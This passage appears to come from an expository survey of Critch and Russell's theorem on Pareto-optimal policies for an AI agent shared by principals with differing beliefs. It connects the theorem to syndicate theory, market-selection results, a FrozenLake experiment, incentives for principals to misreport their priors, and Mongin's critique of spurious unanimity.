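These weights apply to values calculated before the agent observes anything. To work out what the agent should do after an observation, Critch and Russell rewrite the weighted sum as the value of a single POMDP. In this *mixture POMDP*, a biased coin is flipped before the first step and sets a hidden index B to 1 with probability w₁ and to 2 with probability w₂. If B is 1, the environment follows Alice's POMDP and the agent's goal is Alice's utility, and if B is 2, both come from Bob's POMDP. The agent never observes B. A policy's expected utility in the mixture is exactly w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π), so a Pareto-optimal policy is an optimal policy for some mixture.

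This is close to the standard method in Bayesian reinforcement learning, which puts the unknown dynamics θ into the hidden state, except that here the index selects a utility function as well as the dynamics.

As the agent acts, it can update its belief about the index by Bayes' rule. If mⱼ(h) is principal j's predictive probability for the history h, then

P(B = j | h) ∝ wⱼmⱼ(h)

The linear pool's weights changed by the same formula. Both principals know the agent's policy, so they give each of its actions the same probability. That probability cancels in the formula, so the agent's actions are not evidence for either principal's prior.

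The last step uses Bellman's principle of optimality. A policy is optimal for a POMDP if, after every history that could occur, its action maximises expected utility on the assumption that it will also act optimally later. In the mixture, that expected utility is the average of Alice's and Bob's, weighted by the probabilities of the index. The constant that makes these probabilities add to 1 is the same for every action, so we can drop it. After history h, the agent must therefore choose the action a, or a random mixture of equally good actions, that maximises

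w₁m₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂m₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h, a]

E₁ is the expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ is the expectation under Bob's, both updated on h. They depend on what the agent will do later, so we calculate the policy backwards from the final step. If both principals gave a history probability zero, both terms are zero and the agent may take any action after that history. With more than two principals, the sum has one term for each.

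### Acting on the formula

Under the formula, the agent must judge each principal's interests by that principal's own model of the world and multiply each principal's starting weight by their predictive probability.

The route example shows what it means to use each principal's own model. After the ten earlier trips, Alice's forecast for the risky route is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.625. Suppose the safe route now pays 0.65, and the agent has one parcel for each of them, and each cares only about their own. The agent should send Alice's parcel by the risky route and Bob's by the safe one. If it used the linear pool's forecast of 0.731 for both parcels, it would send both by the risky route. Bob would expect to do worse, and Alice would gain nothing.

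If one van must carry both parcels, the agent has to compromise, and the predictive probabilities affect its choice. With equal starting weights, Alice's influence weight is now 0.846, as in the linear pool. The risky route is therefore again worth 0.731, and the van takes it.

The change in weights also affects decisions unrelated to the road. Suppose the agent has a free day after the ten trips and can spend all of it on Alice's errands, all of it on Bob's, or half on each. As with the cake, a whole day is worth 30 to each of them, half a day 20 and no time 0. Alice gets the whole day after seven or more successes, Bob gets it after three or fewer, and otherwise they share it. Before the first trip, each expects about 23.7 from this arrangement, compared with 20 from always sharing the day. This is *bet settling*, the transfer of influence to the principal whose prior predicted the observations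 better.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, m₁ and m₂ are equal after every history. This common factor drops out, and the agent maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ under their shared beliefs, with weights that never change. Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's formula as this special case. If Alice and Bob instead have the same utility function but different priors, the mixture POMDP is the linear pool from the previous section, updated by Bayes' rule. A policy is then Pareto optimal only if it is optimal for some linear pool of their priors.

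The formula does not contradict Mongin's 1995 result, because the agent is not a planner with one belief and one utility function over outcomes. The agent puts more weight on Alice having cake when the cake is red, although neither principal cares about the colour. It can do this because the hidden index pairs each principal's utility function with that principal's beliefs.

We could take the index literally, as an unknown fact about which principal is right about both the world and what is worth pursuing. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) finds this reading a bit unnatural, because the index is a fiction that creates a correlation between what is and what ought to be. Even if Alice never changes her utility function and revises only her beliefs, the agent would behave as if seeing a red cake were evidence about whose utility function is correct. Critch suggests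 that a person who approximates such a mixture might experience these updates as finding the answer to a moral question. This suggestion is speculative, and the theorem does not depend on it.

### How much disagreement makes a bet worthwhile

With equal starting weights, the agent gives Alice a red cake only if 30m₁ is more than 20m₁ + 20m₂, which means her predictive probability must be more than twice Bob's. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, the likelihood ratio is 9, so the agent settles the bet. If Alice had given red a probability of 60% and Bob 40%, the ratio would be only 1.5, and the agent would halve the cake whatever its colour. Both would agree to this, because each would value the bet at 18 and half the cake at 20.

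The threshold of 2 comes from how much they value half a cake. If half were worth 15, half as much as a whole cake, any disagreement would justify the bet. If it were worth 28, the ratio would have to exceed 14, and even beliefs of 90% and 10% would lead to an equal split. The weights always move with the evidence, but the agent's action changes only when they have moved far enough, so different priors do not always produce a visible bet.

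The example also shows that an observation can be useful to two principals who share a robot even if it would be useful to neither alone. If either Alice or Bob were the sole owner, the robot would give its owner the cake without checking the colour. When they share the robot, seeing the colour raises the value of the best even-handed policy from 20 to 27 for each of them, so both would want it to look even if looking lowered each one's payoff by 5. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, where the person holding the money has to look up the answer even though it may not affect anyone's plans.

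Critch and Russell think that people negotiating a contract will tend to build in such bets without noticing, to the extent that they aim for Pareto optimality. Making the bets explicit might lead to contracts that both sides like better. But they are mainly concerned with powerful AI systems. If two nations can't agree on a policy for a system they would own jointly, each may build its own, and a race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. A shared system is more attractive if each nation expects 27 from it rather than 20. That advantage depends on the nations' disagreement, however. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, doubt that society must always endorse a unanimous preference, an objection discussed in a later section.

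### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors. Critch and Russell call the assumption about priors critical. When Alice hears that Bob is 90% sure of green, she may take this as evidence and become less sure of red. The theorem applies only once each knows what the other believes and neither wants to change their mind. If talking moved them from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the bet would no longer be worth making. Critch's doubts about common knowledge suggest that real principals may meet this condition only roughly.

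Bob may also know something that Alice does not. Critch suggests she might then accept a smaller weight in exchange for his information, but the theorem does not include this trade.

In general, the agent must be able to remember its whole history. When utilities are sums of rewards, it only needs to keep each principal's current belief and the ratio of their influence weights.

The agent must also be able to randomise, as a variation on the cake example shows. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure of red while Bob is still 90% sure of green. With equal starting weights, the agent gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. Bob expects 27, but Alice expects only 18, so she would rather always halve the cake. If her starting weight is 0.55 instead, the agent gives her a red cake and halves a green one. She then expects 26, but Bob expects only 18, so he would rather always halve the cake. The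 agent can satisfy both by tossing a coin when the cake is green to decide whether to give it to Bob or halve it. Alice then expects 22 and Bob 22.5.

The coin toss is optimal only if Alice's weight is exactly 9/17, or about 0.53, and at that weight the two policies without a coin toss are also optimal. Critch notes that, in general, the optimal points for given weights are either a corner or an edge of the polygon, and when they are an edge, the formula does not determine which point on it the agent should aim for.

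The theorem also does not determine the weights. Giving every cake to Alice is Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. A workable agreement has to give each principal at least their fallback, which is what they would get if the negotiation failed. The variation above shows that equal weights do not guarantee this when the fallback is an equal split.

Critch also points out that principals may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. In the same variation, suppose the agent uses equal starting weights and accepts whatever Alice tells it. If she truthfully reports 60%, she expects 18. If she reports 50% instead, the likelihood ratio for a green cake falls from 2.25 to 1.8, so the agent halves a green cake and still gives her all of a red one. Under her real beliefs she then expects 26, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. She gains by understating her confidence because she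 now gets half the cake if Bob is right that it is green.

The principals must also keep to the policy after they have seen the evidence. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob expects nothing from the bet and would like to return to an equal split. If Alice knew beforehand that he could insist on this, she would value the bet at 18 rather than 27, because she would get half of a red cake and none of a green one. The model rules out such renegotiation, because the principals have no further control over the agent once they have chosen a policy. Critch and Russell leave continuing control to future work. The next section describes a small simulation by Desai and colleagues of how a losing principal's expectations change.

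### Wilson's syndicates

The central idea of this result is much older than 2017. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) studied groups whose members must make a common decision under uncertainty and then share the payoff. The members may differ in their risk tolerance and in the probabilities they assign. Wilson asked when we can construct one utility function and one probability distribution that make the group decide as a single rational person would.

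His analysis builds on a condition that Karl Borch had derived for Pareto-optimal risk sharing. Let x be the group's payoff and s the state of the world that occurs. Let zᵢ be member i's share, fᵢ(s) the density that i gave to s, and Uᵢ′ the extra utility i gets from a little more money. With equal starting weights, the condition is

U₁′(z₁) · f₁(s) = U₂′(z₂) · f₂(s)

If the two sides of the equation were unequal, moving a little money from one member to the other would raise the weighted total. Each member's utility is multiplied by the probability they gave to the state that occurred, as in Critch and Russell's formula. A member who thought that state more likely than the other did therefore gets a larger share than they would have if both had held the same beliefs.

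Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, work through a simple case. Both members have logarithmic utility, and s is a number between 0 and 1. The first member's density for s is 1 throughout, while the second's is 2s, so the second thinks high values more likely. One optimal contract pays them

z₁ = x / (1 + 2s), z₂ = 2sx / (1 + 2s)

The second member receives 64% of the payoff if s turns out to be 0.9 and 17% if it is 0.1. These percentages are also the second member's influence weights in the mixture POMDP when the members start with equal weights, so with logarithmic utility the agent divides the money in proportion to influence. When choosing between projects, the group acts like one person with logarithmic utility and the density ½ + s, which is the equal-weight linear pool of the members' beliefs.

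This does not work for every pair of utility functions. Amershi and Stoeckenius show that if the second member's utility is the square root of their share, no single utility for money and single density can represent the group. A mixture POMDP still can, but only because the index pairs each member's utility with that member's beliefs. Wilson wanted a stricter representation, with one belief and one utility function that could be stated separately.

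Wilson concluded that a group with differing beliefs behaves like one person if and only if, in each state, every member's share is a linear function of the payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary. Their 1981 draft gives a counterexample with three members. Two have logarithmic utility and the densities from the case above. The third has square-root utility and the density ½ + s, which is also the joint belief of the other two. The third member therefore agrees with the pair, so all three can act as one person although their shares are not linear. Linear shares are necessary for the group to act as one person whatever its members believe.

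Economists had also studied decisions over time. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), which Critch and Russell do not cite, Wilson derived a sequential policy for a syndicate in a tractable special case, with explicit formulas that combine the members' risk attitudes and probabilities. So Critch's remark that nobody had worked out until 2017 what to do for principals with different beliefs needs qualifying.

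Critch and Russell's theorem still adds to Wilson's 1968 model, which requires a payoff that the group can divide, such as money. In their model there may be nothing to divide, and the agent may have to choose one route or one goal for everybody. The agent's actions can also change the environment and determine what evidence it gets. The formula covers every history of any finite POMDP, so an ordinary planning method can in principle compute the policy, though the complexity results in the previous section show that this may be slow.

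The two approaches also differ in what a new member needs to know. In Amershi and Stoeckenius's three-member group, the second and third members could not form a syndicate by themselves. To recruit the first, they would each have to disclose their beliefs and utility function, because no joint summary exists. An agent that plans with a mixture POMDP already keeps each principal's beliefs and utility function, so it can add a principal by giving the index one more value, once all the principals agree on the new weights.

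## How influence shifts over time and what the losing principal can do

Once the agent is running, every observation that Alice and Bob predicted differently moves influence from one of them to the other. Both accept this because each expects to gain from it.

### Why both expect to gain influence

In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and a green one lowers it to 0.1. She is 90% sure of red, so she expects a weight of 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. Bob also expects his own weight to be 0.82.

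The same holds for any two priors. Let m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ be the probability that the mixture gives to a history, and let R = m₁/m, so that Alice's new weight is w₁R. By her own prior, she expects it to be

w₁ Σ m₁ · (m₁/m) = w₁ Σ m · R² = w₁(1 + Var(R)) ≥ w₁

The variance is that of R under the mixture, where R has a mean of 1. For the cake, R is 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.64 and Alice expects her weight to become 0.5 · 1.64 = 0.82. She expects no change only if the two priors make the same predictions. In the route example, she expects her weight to rise from 0.5 to 0.68 after ten trips by the risky route and to 0.74 in the long run.

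The argument applies at every later step, even to a principal who is losing influence. Suppose the agent divides a series of cakes and neither principal changes their forecast. If the first cake is red, Bob's weight falls to 0.1. But he is still 90% sure the next cake will be green, which would bring his weight back to 0.5, so he expects it to be 0.45 after that cake.

### Two fixed forecasts

How far the weights move depends on whether the principals can learn. Suppose Alice is certain that the risky route succeeds at a rate of exactly 2/3 and Bob is certain that the rate is 1/3, so neither can learn. Each success then doubles the odds in Alice's favour, and each failure halves them. After eight successes in ten trips, the odds are 2⁶, or 64 to 1. With their original Beta priors, which gave the same forecasts for the first trip, the odds were only 5.5 to 1.

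In general, if the observations are independent and have true probabilities p, each one adds log(p₁/p₂) to the log odds, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to it. By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches

D(p‖p₂) − D(p‖p₁)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a principal's forecast from the truth. If the true success rate is 0.8, the divergence is 0.063 bits for Alice and 0.663 bits for Bob, so the base-2 log odds grow by 0.6 per trip. After a hundred trips with eighty successes, Bob's weight is about 10⁻¹⁸.

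The principal whose weight tends to 1 may still be wrong. If the true rate is 0.55, Alice's weight tends to 1 because her forecast of 2/3 is closer than Bob's 1/3, but the average of their forecasts, 0.5, is closer than either. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticizes market models in which only the most accurate person survives, because they lose the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases. This loss can affect an agent even when its principals share an aim. Suppose the safe route gives a reward of 0.6 and the agent can also watch other drivers on the risky one. With equal weights, the agent correctly takes the safe route. Once Alice's weight passes 0.8, it switches to the risky route, where the average reward is 0.55.

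If the true rate is exactly one half, the log odds have no drift. QuantEcon's lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* explains that in such a case the weights swing between values near 0 and near 1 and never settle.

The lecture also simulates two people with fixed beliefs who divide a constant income in proportion to their weights, over 10,000 runs of 100 periods each. The first person's average final share is 1.000 when their own model generates the data and 0.000 when the second person's model does. In a third set of runs, a coin toss each period decides which model generates the data, and the first person's final share averages 0.922. The first person's forecast is more spread out, and its divergence from the coin-toss process is 0.073, compared with 0.281 for the second person's.

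### Priors that overlap

Alice and Bob can both learn if they have their original Beta priors. Each predictive probability is then an average of the likelihood θˢ(1−θ)ᶠ over that principal's prior. After many trips, the likelihood is negligible except in a narrow band around the observed success rate. Each prior's density is almost constant within the band, so the predictive probability is close to that density times a factor that is the same for both principals. The factor cancels, and the likelihood ratio approaches

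p₁(θ*) / p₂(θ*)

where θ* is the true rate. At 0.8 this gives the limit of 16 found earlier, so from an even start Alice's weight approaches 16/17, or 0.94. If 80% of the trips succeed throughout, it is 0.85 after ten trips, 0.93 after a hundred and 0.94 after a thousand. By then the two forecasts differ by only 0.002.

*The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2007) proves a result of this kind for investors who trade assets. If every investor's prior includes the truth and they agree about how the data depend on it, their portfolios converge with probability one. In the limit, they all know the true probabilities, but their relative wealth still depends on the density each prior gave to the truth.

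The shift in influence lasts even after the principals come to agree. The earlier policy gave all of the agent's free days to one principal whenever the likelihood ratio exceeded 2. At a ratio of 16, Alice gets every free day from then on because of Bob's earlier forecast, even though he now agrees with her about the road.

Bob could foresee this risk. By his prior, there was a 10% chance that he would end up with no free days, a 21% chance that they would share each one and a 69% chance that he would get them all. He therefore valued a free day in the distant future at 24.9, compared with 20 for an equal split.

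Influence shifts further when the priors are firmer. With Beta(40,20) for Alice and Beta(20,40) for Bob, the limiting ratio at a true rate of 0.8 is 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. Bob would still learn the true rate eventually, but he would have practically no influence left.

### Which traders survive

Economists reached similar results by studying markets. The conjecture that competition moves wealth to people with more realistic beliefs dates back to Alchian in 1950 and Friedman in 1953, according to QuantEcon. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that when traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, their shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian agent's probabilities for the traders' models would. Market prices are then the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by wealth.

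The first formal results were mixed. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that people with inaccurate forecasts could survive if everyone followed the same savings rule and nobody maximised the expected logarithm of the next outcome, according to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000). Sandroni let people choose how much to save and found that, among people with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the others.

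*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. This version does not depend on trading, so it is more useful for a shared agent, which follows a Pareto-optimal policy without any market.

The proof starts from the condition that Borch and Wilson used for sharing risk. If β₁ and β₂ are the discount factors and c₁ and c₂ are what Alice and Bob consume at step t, then

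u₂′(c₂)/u₁′(c₁) is proportional to (β₁/β₂)ᵗ · m₁/m₂

If the right-hand side grows without limit, Bob's marginal utility must too, because the total to be shared is bounded and so Alice's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. Bob's marginal utility grows without limit only as his consumption goes to zero. The principals' attitudes to risk affect how fast he loses his share, but not whether he does.

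For fixed forecasts of independent events, Blume and Easley's survey summarizes this with a *survival index*, log βᵢ − D(p‖pᵢ). Anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes. Patience can therefore make up for a mistaken belief. Suppose Alice knows that the true rate is 0.8 and has a discount factor of 0.95 per trip, while Bob is certain that the rate is 0.75 and has a discount factor of 0.96. Her index is −0.051 and his is −0.048, so she vanishes even though she is right. Because she is less patient, she trades future influence for more influence now.

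Beker and Espino explain that the survivors in Sandroni's theorem must have priors that merge with the truth in the strong sense of Blackwell and Dubins. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition if the true rate is exactly 0.8, because a continuous prior gives probability zero to any exact rate. Blume and Easley have a theorem that does cover Alice and Bob. They show that, among learners whose priors include the truth, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate drive out those with more.

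Suppose Alice assumes a single success rate, Bob allows for different rates in the morning and the afternoon, and both have flat priors over their rates. The agent makes half its trips in each period. If the rate is 0.8 all day, Bob's weight typically falls from 0.5 to about 0.16 after a hundred trips and 0.02 after ten thousand, because he spreads his predictions over more possibilities while he learns the two rates. If the rate is 0.9 in the morning and 0.7 in the afternoon, his weight rises to about 0.81 after a hundred trips, and Alice's then shrinks exponentially. In the long run, a principal loses influence more slowly by allowing for a difference that doesn't exist than by ruling out one that does.

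The conclusions of these theorems depend on more than good forecasts. If the total to be shared grows or shrinks without bound, attitudes to risk can matter too. People with accurate beliefs may also lose if they can't bet on them. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two people save by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other thinks the asset triples their money. The optimist saves more, and the accurate investor's share of their joint wealth falls from one half at the first date to 2.5% at the tenth. An asset that paid off only if the optimist was wrong would have let the accurate investor profit from the mistake. Coury finds that incomplete markets let a range of beliefs survive, whatever the discount factors, and that some of these beliefs never merge with the truth.

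### The FrozenLake experiment

In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell tested the policy in a small computer simulation. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Their version had two goals, one for each principal. Principal 1 believed that every move succeeds. Principal 2 believed that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent could always see where it was.

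The only hidden fact was which principal's model was true, so the agent's belief was a single probability. Desai and colleagues computed the policy by point-based value iteration, which estimates values for a limited set of beliefs, here 331, instead of the whole continuum.

In the first run, no move could fail. The agent set out for Principal 2's goal, but each successful move multiplied the odds in favour of Principal 1 by 1/0.8. By frame 9, eight successful moves had raised those odds by a factor of about 6, and the agent turned and went to Principal 1's goal. Desai and colleagues then ran the same policy in the slippery world. The first move slipped, which Principal 1 had considered impossible, so Principal 1's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to Principal 2's goal.

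At each point, they also ran 100 simulations of the agent's future under the losing principal's own model to estimate how much reward that principal would expect. In the first run, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9 and then fell sharply. Until then, it had reason to expect that a slip would soon settle the matter. In the second run, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed after a single move.

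Even on slippery ice, eight moves in a row succeed about one time in six, so Principal 2 could fall behind by bad luck and recover after a single slip. Principal 1 could never recover, because their prior gave the slippery model zero probability. Any principal who gives a model zero probability risks losing all their influence if that model is correct. If Principal 1 had given the slippery model even 1% of their prior, no record could have moved the odds against them by more than a factor of 100.

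The single grid-world experiment shows that an ordinary planning method can compute the policy and that the weights move as the theorem requires, but it is little evidence about anything larger. Conference reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues complained that the problem had very few states and that nothing in the physical environment was hidden. One reviewer also objected that the agent planned with models it was given in advance, and so was not doing reinforcement learning. QuantEcon's simulation applies the same weight rule to far more runs, but its two people only divide an income, so there is no agent whose actions could change the environment.

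### Exit and renegotiation

Desai and colleagues estimated the loser's expectations because a principal who expects little from the agent may end the cooperation. The temptation to leave depends partly on whether the loser has changed their mind. In the cake series, after a red cake has cut Bob's weight to 0.1, his fixed forecast leads him to expect 18 from the second cake and 24.3 from the third. If he could leave and get half of every later cake, worth 20 each time, he would leave if only one cake remained. He would stay if two remained, because he expects 42.3 from staying and would get 40 by leaving. In the route example, Bob does learn. Once his forecasts have merged with Alice's, he has no prospect of regaining influence and would accept any exit worth more than his remaining share. An open-minded loser may therefore be harder to hold to the agreement than a stubborn one.

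If the principals can foresee exit, they can limit their bet in advance. Return to a single cake, and suppose that once its colour is known, the loser can leave and secure something worth x, up to 20. To keep the loser in, the agent can toss a biased coin that gives a probability x/20 of halving the cake and otherwise gives it all to the winner. (The loser must decide before the toss.) By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each then value the agreement at

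27 − 0.35x

The agreement is therefore worth less to both principals beforehand when the losing one can get more by leaving. At x = 10 each expects 23.5, and at x = 20 they are back to an equal split.

Another possibility is to reset the weights to one half before every new cake. Bob then has the same reason to continue after a loss as he had at the start. For the third cake, each principal would initially expect 27 with resets and 29.2 without them, so this protection reduces their expectations modestly here. The reduction would be larger if the principals' forecasts were closer together, because a single observation might then never justify giving either of them a whole cake.

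Economists have studied both limits. *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability* (Beker and Espino, 2015) combines differing beliefs with agreements that are hard to enforce. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare unrestricted trade with borrowing limits and transaction costs when people's beliefs differ.

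### False reports

A principal can also protect themselves by misreporting their prior before the agent starts. In the earlier variation, where a truthful report left Alice worse off than an even split, she gained by claiming to be 50% sure of red instead of 60%. Any claim between 20% and 55% would also have worked.

The incentive exists even when the truthful agreement is good for both. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red, as in the original example. The table lists the values Alice and Bob expect given their real beliefs, with Alice's first.

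| | Bob reports 90% green | Bob reports 50% green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% red | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice and Bob are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by claiming 50%, whatever the other reports. But if both do so, the agent sees no disagreement and halves every cake, and they lose the whole gain from the bet.

Alice still has a motive to cheat under the scheme, although one of the reviewers thought that it removes this motive because principals gain by supplying a model that predicts well. Alice wants influence only to get cake, and she already has more than enough to get a red cake. By overstating the chance of green, she trades some of that surplus for influence in the case where she would otherwise get nothing.

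Principals can still gain by misreporting their priors when the agent can divide the payoff finely. With logarithmic utility, each principal's share equals their influence weight. If Bob truthfully reports 90% for green and the starting weights are equal, Alice's best report for red is 63% instead of her true 90%. If her starting weight is only 0.05, her best report is 86%. Her share is then almost proportional to the probability she reported for the colour that appears, and honest reporting maximizes the expected logarithm of that probability. So an agent with many principals, none of them powerful, may get more honest priors than an agent with two.

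These incentives also make it hard to choose the starting weights. If the principals fix equal weights before they know each other's beliefs, one of them may prefer an even split, as Alice does when she is 60% sure of red. If the agent instead adjusts the weights so that all principals expect at least as much as they would from an even split, judged by their reported beliefs, it rewards a different lie. Suppose the agent uses the earlier coin toss whenever Alice reports 60%, so that it halves a green cake half of the time. If Alice is really 90% sure of red, she gains by reporting 60%, because she then expects 28 instead of 27, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 22.5.

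Even honest principals may be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough, as another reviewer objected. Asking for simple priors, such as Beta counts, would make this easier and could also help expose principals who know nothing but report a prior anyway. Pomatto and colleagues show that if experts may report any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, an ignorant expert can probably pass every test that an honest, informed expert would be likely to pass. If experts may report only opinions for which the merging theorem holds, which include all countably additive ones, some tests can expose ignorant experts.

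One such test fixes a sequence of results in advance, such as unbroken success, and rejects a prior once the sequence is long enough that the prior gave it a probability below 5%. Four successes in a row would reject Bob's Beta(2,4), while it would take sixteen to reject Alice's Beta(4,2). This test can expose a prior that fits the road badly, but it can't show whether a principal believes what they reported. If Alice falsely claimed 50% for a single cake, the test could never reject her claim, because it gives either colour a probability of one half, which is above the 5% threshold.

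## Whether agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs should count

The argument for shifting weights depends on the premise that a policy is better if every principal prefers it in advance. Economists call this the *ex ante Pareto principle*. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake's colour to an equal split, so an agent that follows the principle cannot halve every cake. But their reasons conflict, because Alice expects a red cake and Bob expects a green one.

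### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that agreement should not count when it rests on conflicting beliefs. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced other economists for years before a journal published it.

In his example, the people of a poor country with old crafts and traditional farming are considering a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The other group values the old way of life and expects the bridge to leave it alone while adding some convenience, because they think the neighbour's businesses will take little interest in such a small country. Everyone wants the bridge, but the second group would presumably oppose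 it if they accepted the first group's forecast.

Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that the parties agree on a choice for conflicting reasons, because their beliefs and their aims both differ. He argues that an observer who ranks options for a society needs reasons for the ranking. A preference alone is not a reason, since it may express only a taste, or people may not have thought about all the consequences. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons, which conflict in this case, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between them. So the agreement gives the organisation no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

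Rational people can agree in this way, and such cases are not rare. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.6, so both think red is the more likely colour. They also agree that a wheel has a 70% chance of stopping on black. Alice then gives a probability of 0.56 to the cake being red and the wheel stopping on black, and Bob gives it 0.42. Alice and Bob would each rather give the cake to Alice if both things happen, and to Bob otherwise, than do the reverse. They would still rather halve the cake, so a spurious agreement need not change what the agent does. Mongin shows that, under Savage's axioms, infinitely many such cases exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

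Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle from the political principle that a society should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide. People sometimes vote for things they don't prefer, and a decision can have an authority that a preference lacks. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for the political principle too, but not a serious enough one to call it into question. The distinction matters for an agent that Alice and Bob share, because their consent to the bet may justify settling it even if their preferences alone would not. But their consent is a weak justification if they don't realise they are betting.

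### What cannot be had together

Impossibility theorems had already given reason to question the Pareto principle. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider a group that forms one belief from its members' beliefs and one set of utilities from its members' utilities, then maximises expected utility. They prove that if the group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and its decisions must be Pareto optimal, then the group's belief is always that of a single member, a dictator.

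Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from preferences. The individuals and the planner all obey Savage's axioms, so each has one probability distribution and one utility function. Mongin also assumes some technical conditions, roughly that no individual's probabilities or utilities are a combination of the others'. A planner who respects every unanimous strict preference must then copy one individual's probabilities or utilities. Under the stronger Pareto principle, the planner must also prefer any option that is better for one person and worse for none, and no planner can meet all the requirements. Without the technical conditions, there may be solutions that give nobody all the power.

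The cake shows where the conflict comes from. Let U₁ and U₂ be Alice's and Bob's utilities for who gets the cake. If the agent can also toss coins between policies, Harsanyi's averaging argument applies to the values that Alice and Bob give to whole policies. An agent that respects all their shared preferences must then maximise a times Alice's value plus b times Bob's, where neither a nor b is negative. With their probabilities filled in, the agent weighs their utilities like this:

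- for a red cake, 0.9a · U₁ + 0.1b · U₂
- for a green cake, 0.1a · U₁ + 0.9b · U₂

An ordinary Bayesian agent has one utility function over outcomes. Its belief about the colour can make one line count for more than the other, but both lines must weigh Alice's utility against Bob's in the same proportion. The proportions are 9a/b for a red cake and a/(9b) for a green one, which are equal only if a or b is zero. The agent must therefore ignore one principal. If the stronger Pareto principle forbids this, there is no solution.

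When principals differ in both beliefs and aims, an agent generally cannot at once respect every preference they share, avoid having a dictator, and act on one belief and one utility function. It can do all three if the principals share either their beliefs or their aims.

9a/b and a/(9b) are the ratios of influence weights in Critch and Russell's policy. The theorems do not apply to this policy because it does not use a single group belief.

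Whatever the cake's colour, halving it gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 40, while the bet gives them 30. Judged by total utility, the agent has picked a policy that is worse in every possible case by choosing the bet. In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) describe the general conflict between respecting what everyone prefers and choosing what is better in every state.

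Mongin reports that most writers who face this dilemma give up the Pareto principle and keep the requirement that the group be rational. He points out that they must still show why a planner should be Bayesian just because the individuals are. His own objection to the Pareto principle avoids this problem because it requires only that the planner have reasons.

### Counting agreement where beliefs coincide

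We could keep the Pareto principle but limit it to agreements that are not spurious. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only when the options depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They show that this restricted principle implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and that its belief is a linear pool of their beliefs.

The duel described earlier, which Dietrich adapted from their paper, illustrates the appeal. Each man gives himself an 85% chance of winning. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, so he expects 0.1 from the duel. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so he expects 0.85. Staying at home is worth 0 to each, so both want to fight. If we average their utilities, a win for the first man is worth 0.5 and a win for the second is worth −2. If we also average their beliefs, each man has an even chance of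 winning, so the group values the duel at −0.75 and calls it off. At least one of the men is badly wrong about his chances, so overruling them seems reasonable.

In the cake example, the restricted principle excludes Alice and Bob's preference for the bet because they disagree about the colour. It includes their preference for halving the cake over a fair coin toss for it, which is worth only 15 to each. With equal utility weights, the agent halves every cake, whatever the pooled belief about the colour, and each principal gets 20.

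But people may also agree about a probability for conflicting reasons. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that contains mostly black balls. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back, and we ask each of them for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball will say 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person drew a white ball too. If both say 0.1, both must have drawn white balls. The number is then certainly even, so any rule that preserves their shared probability gives the wrong answer.

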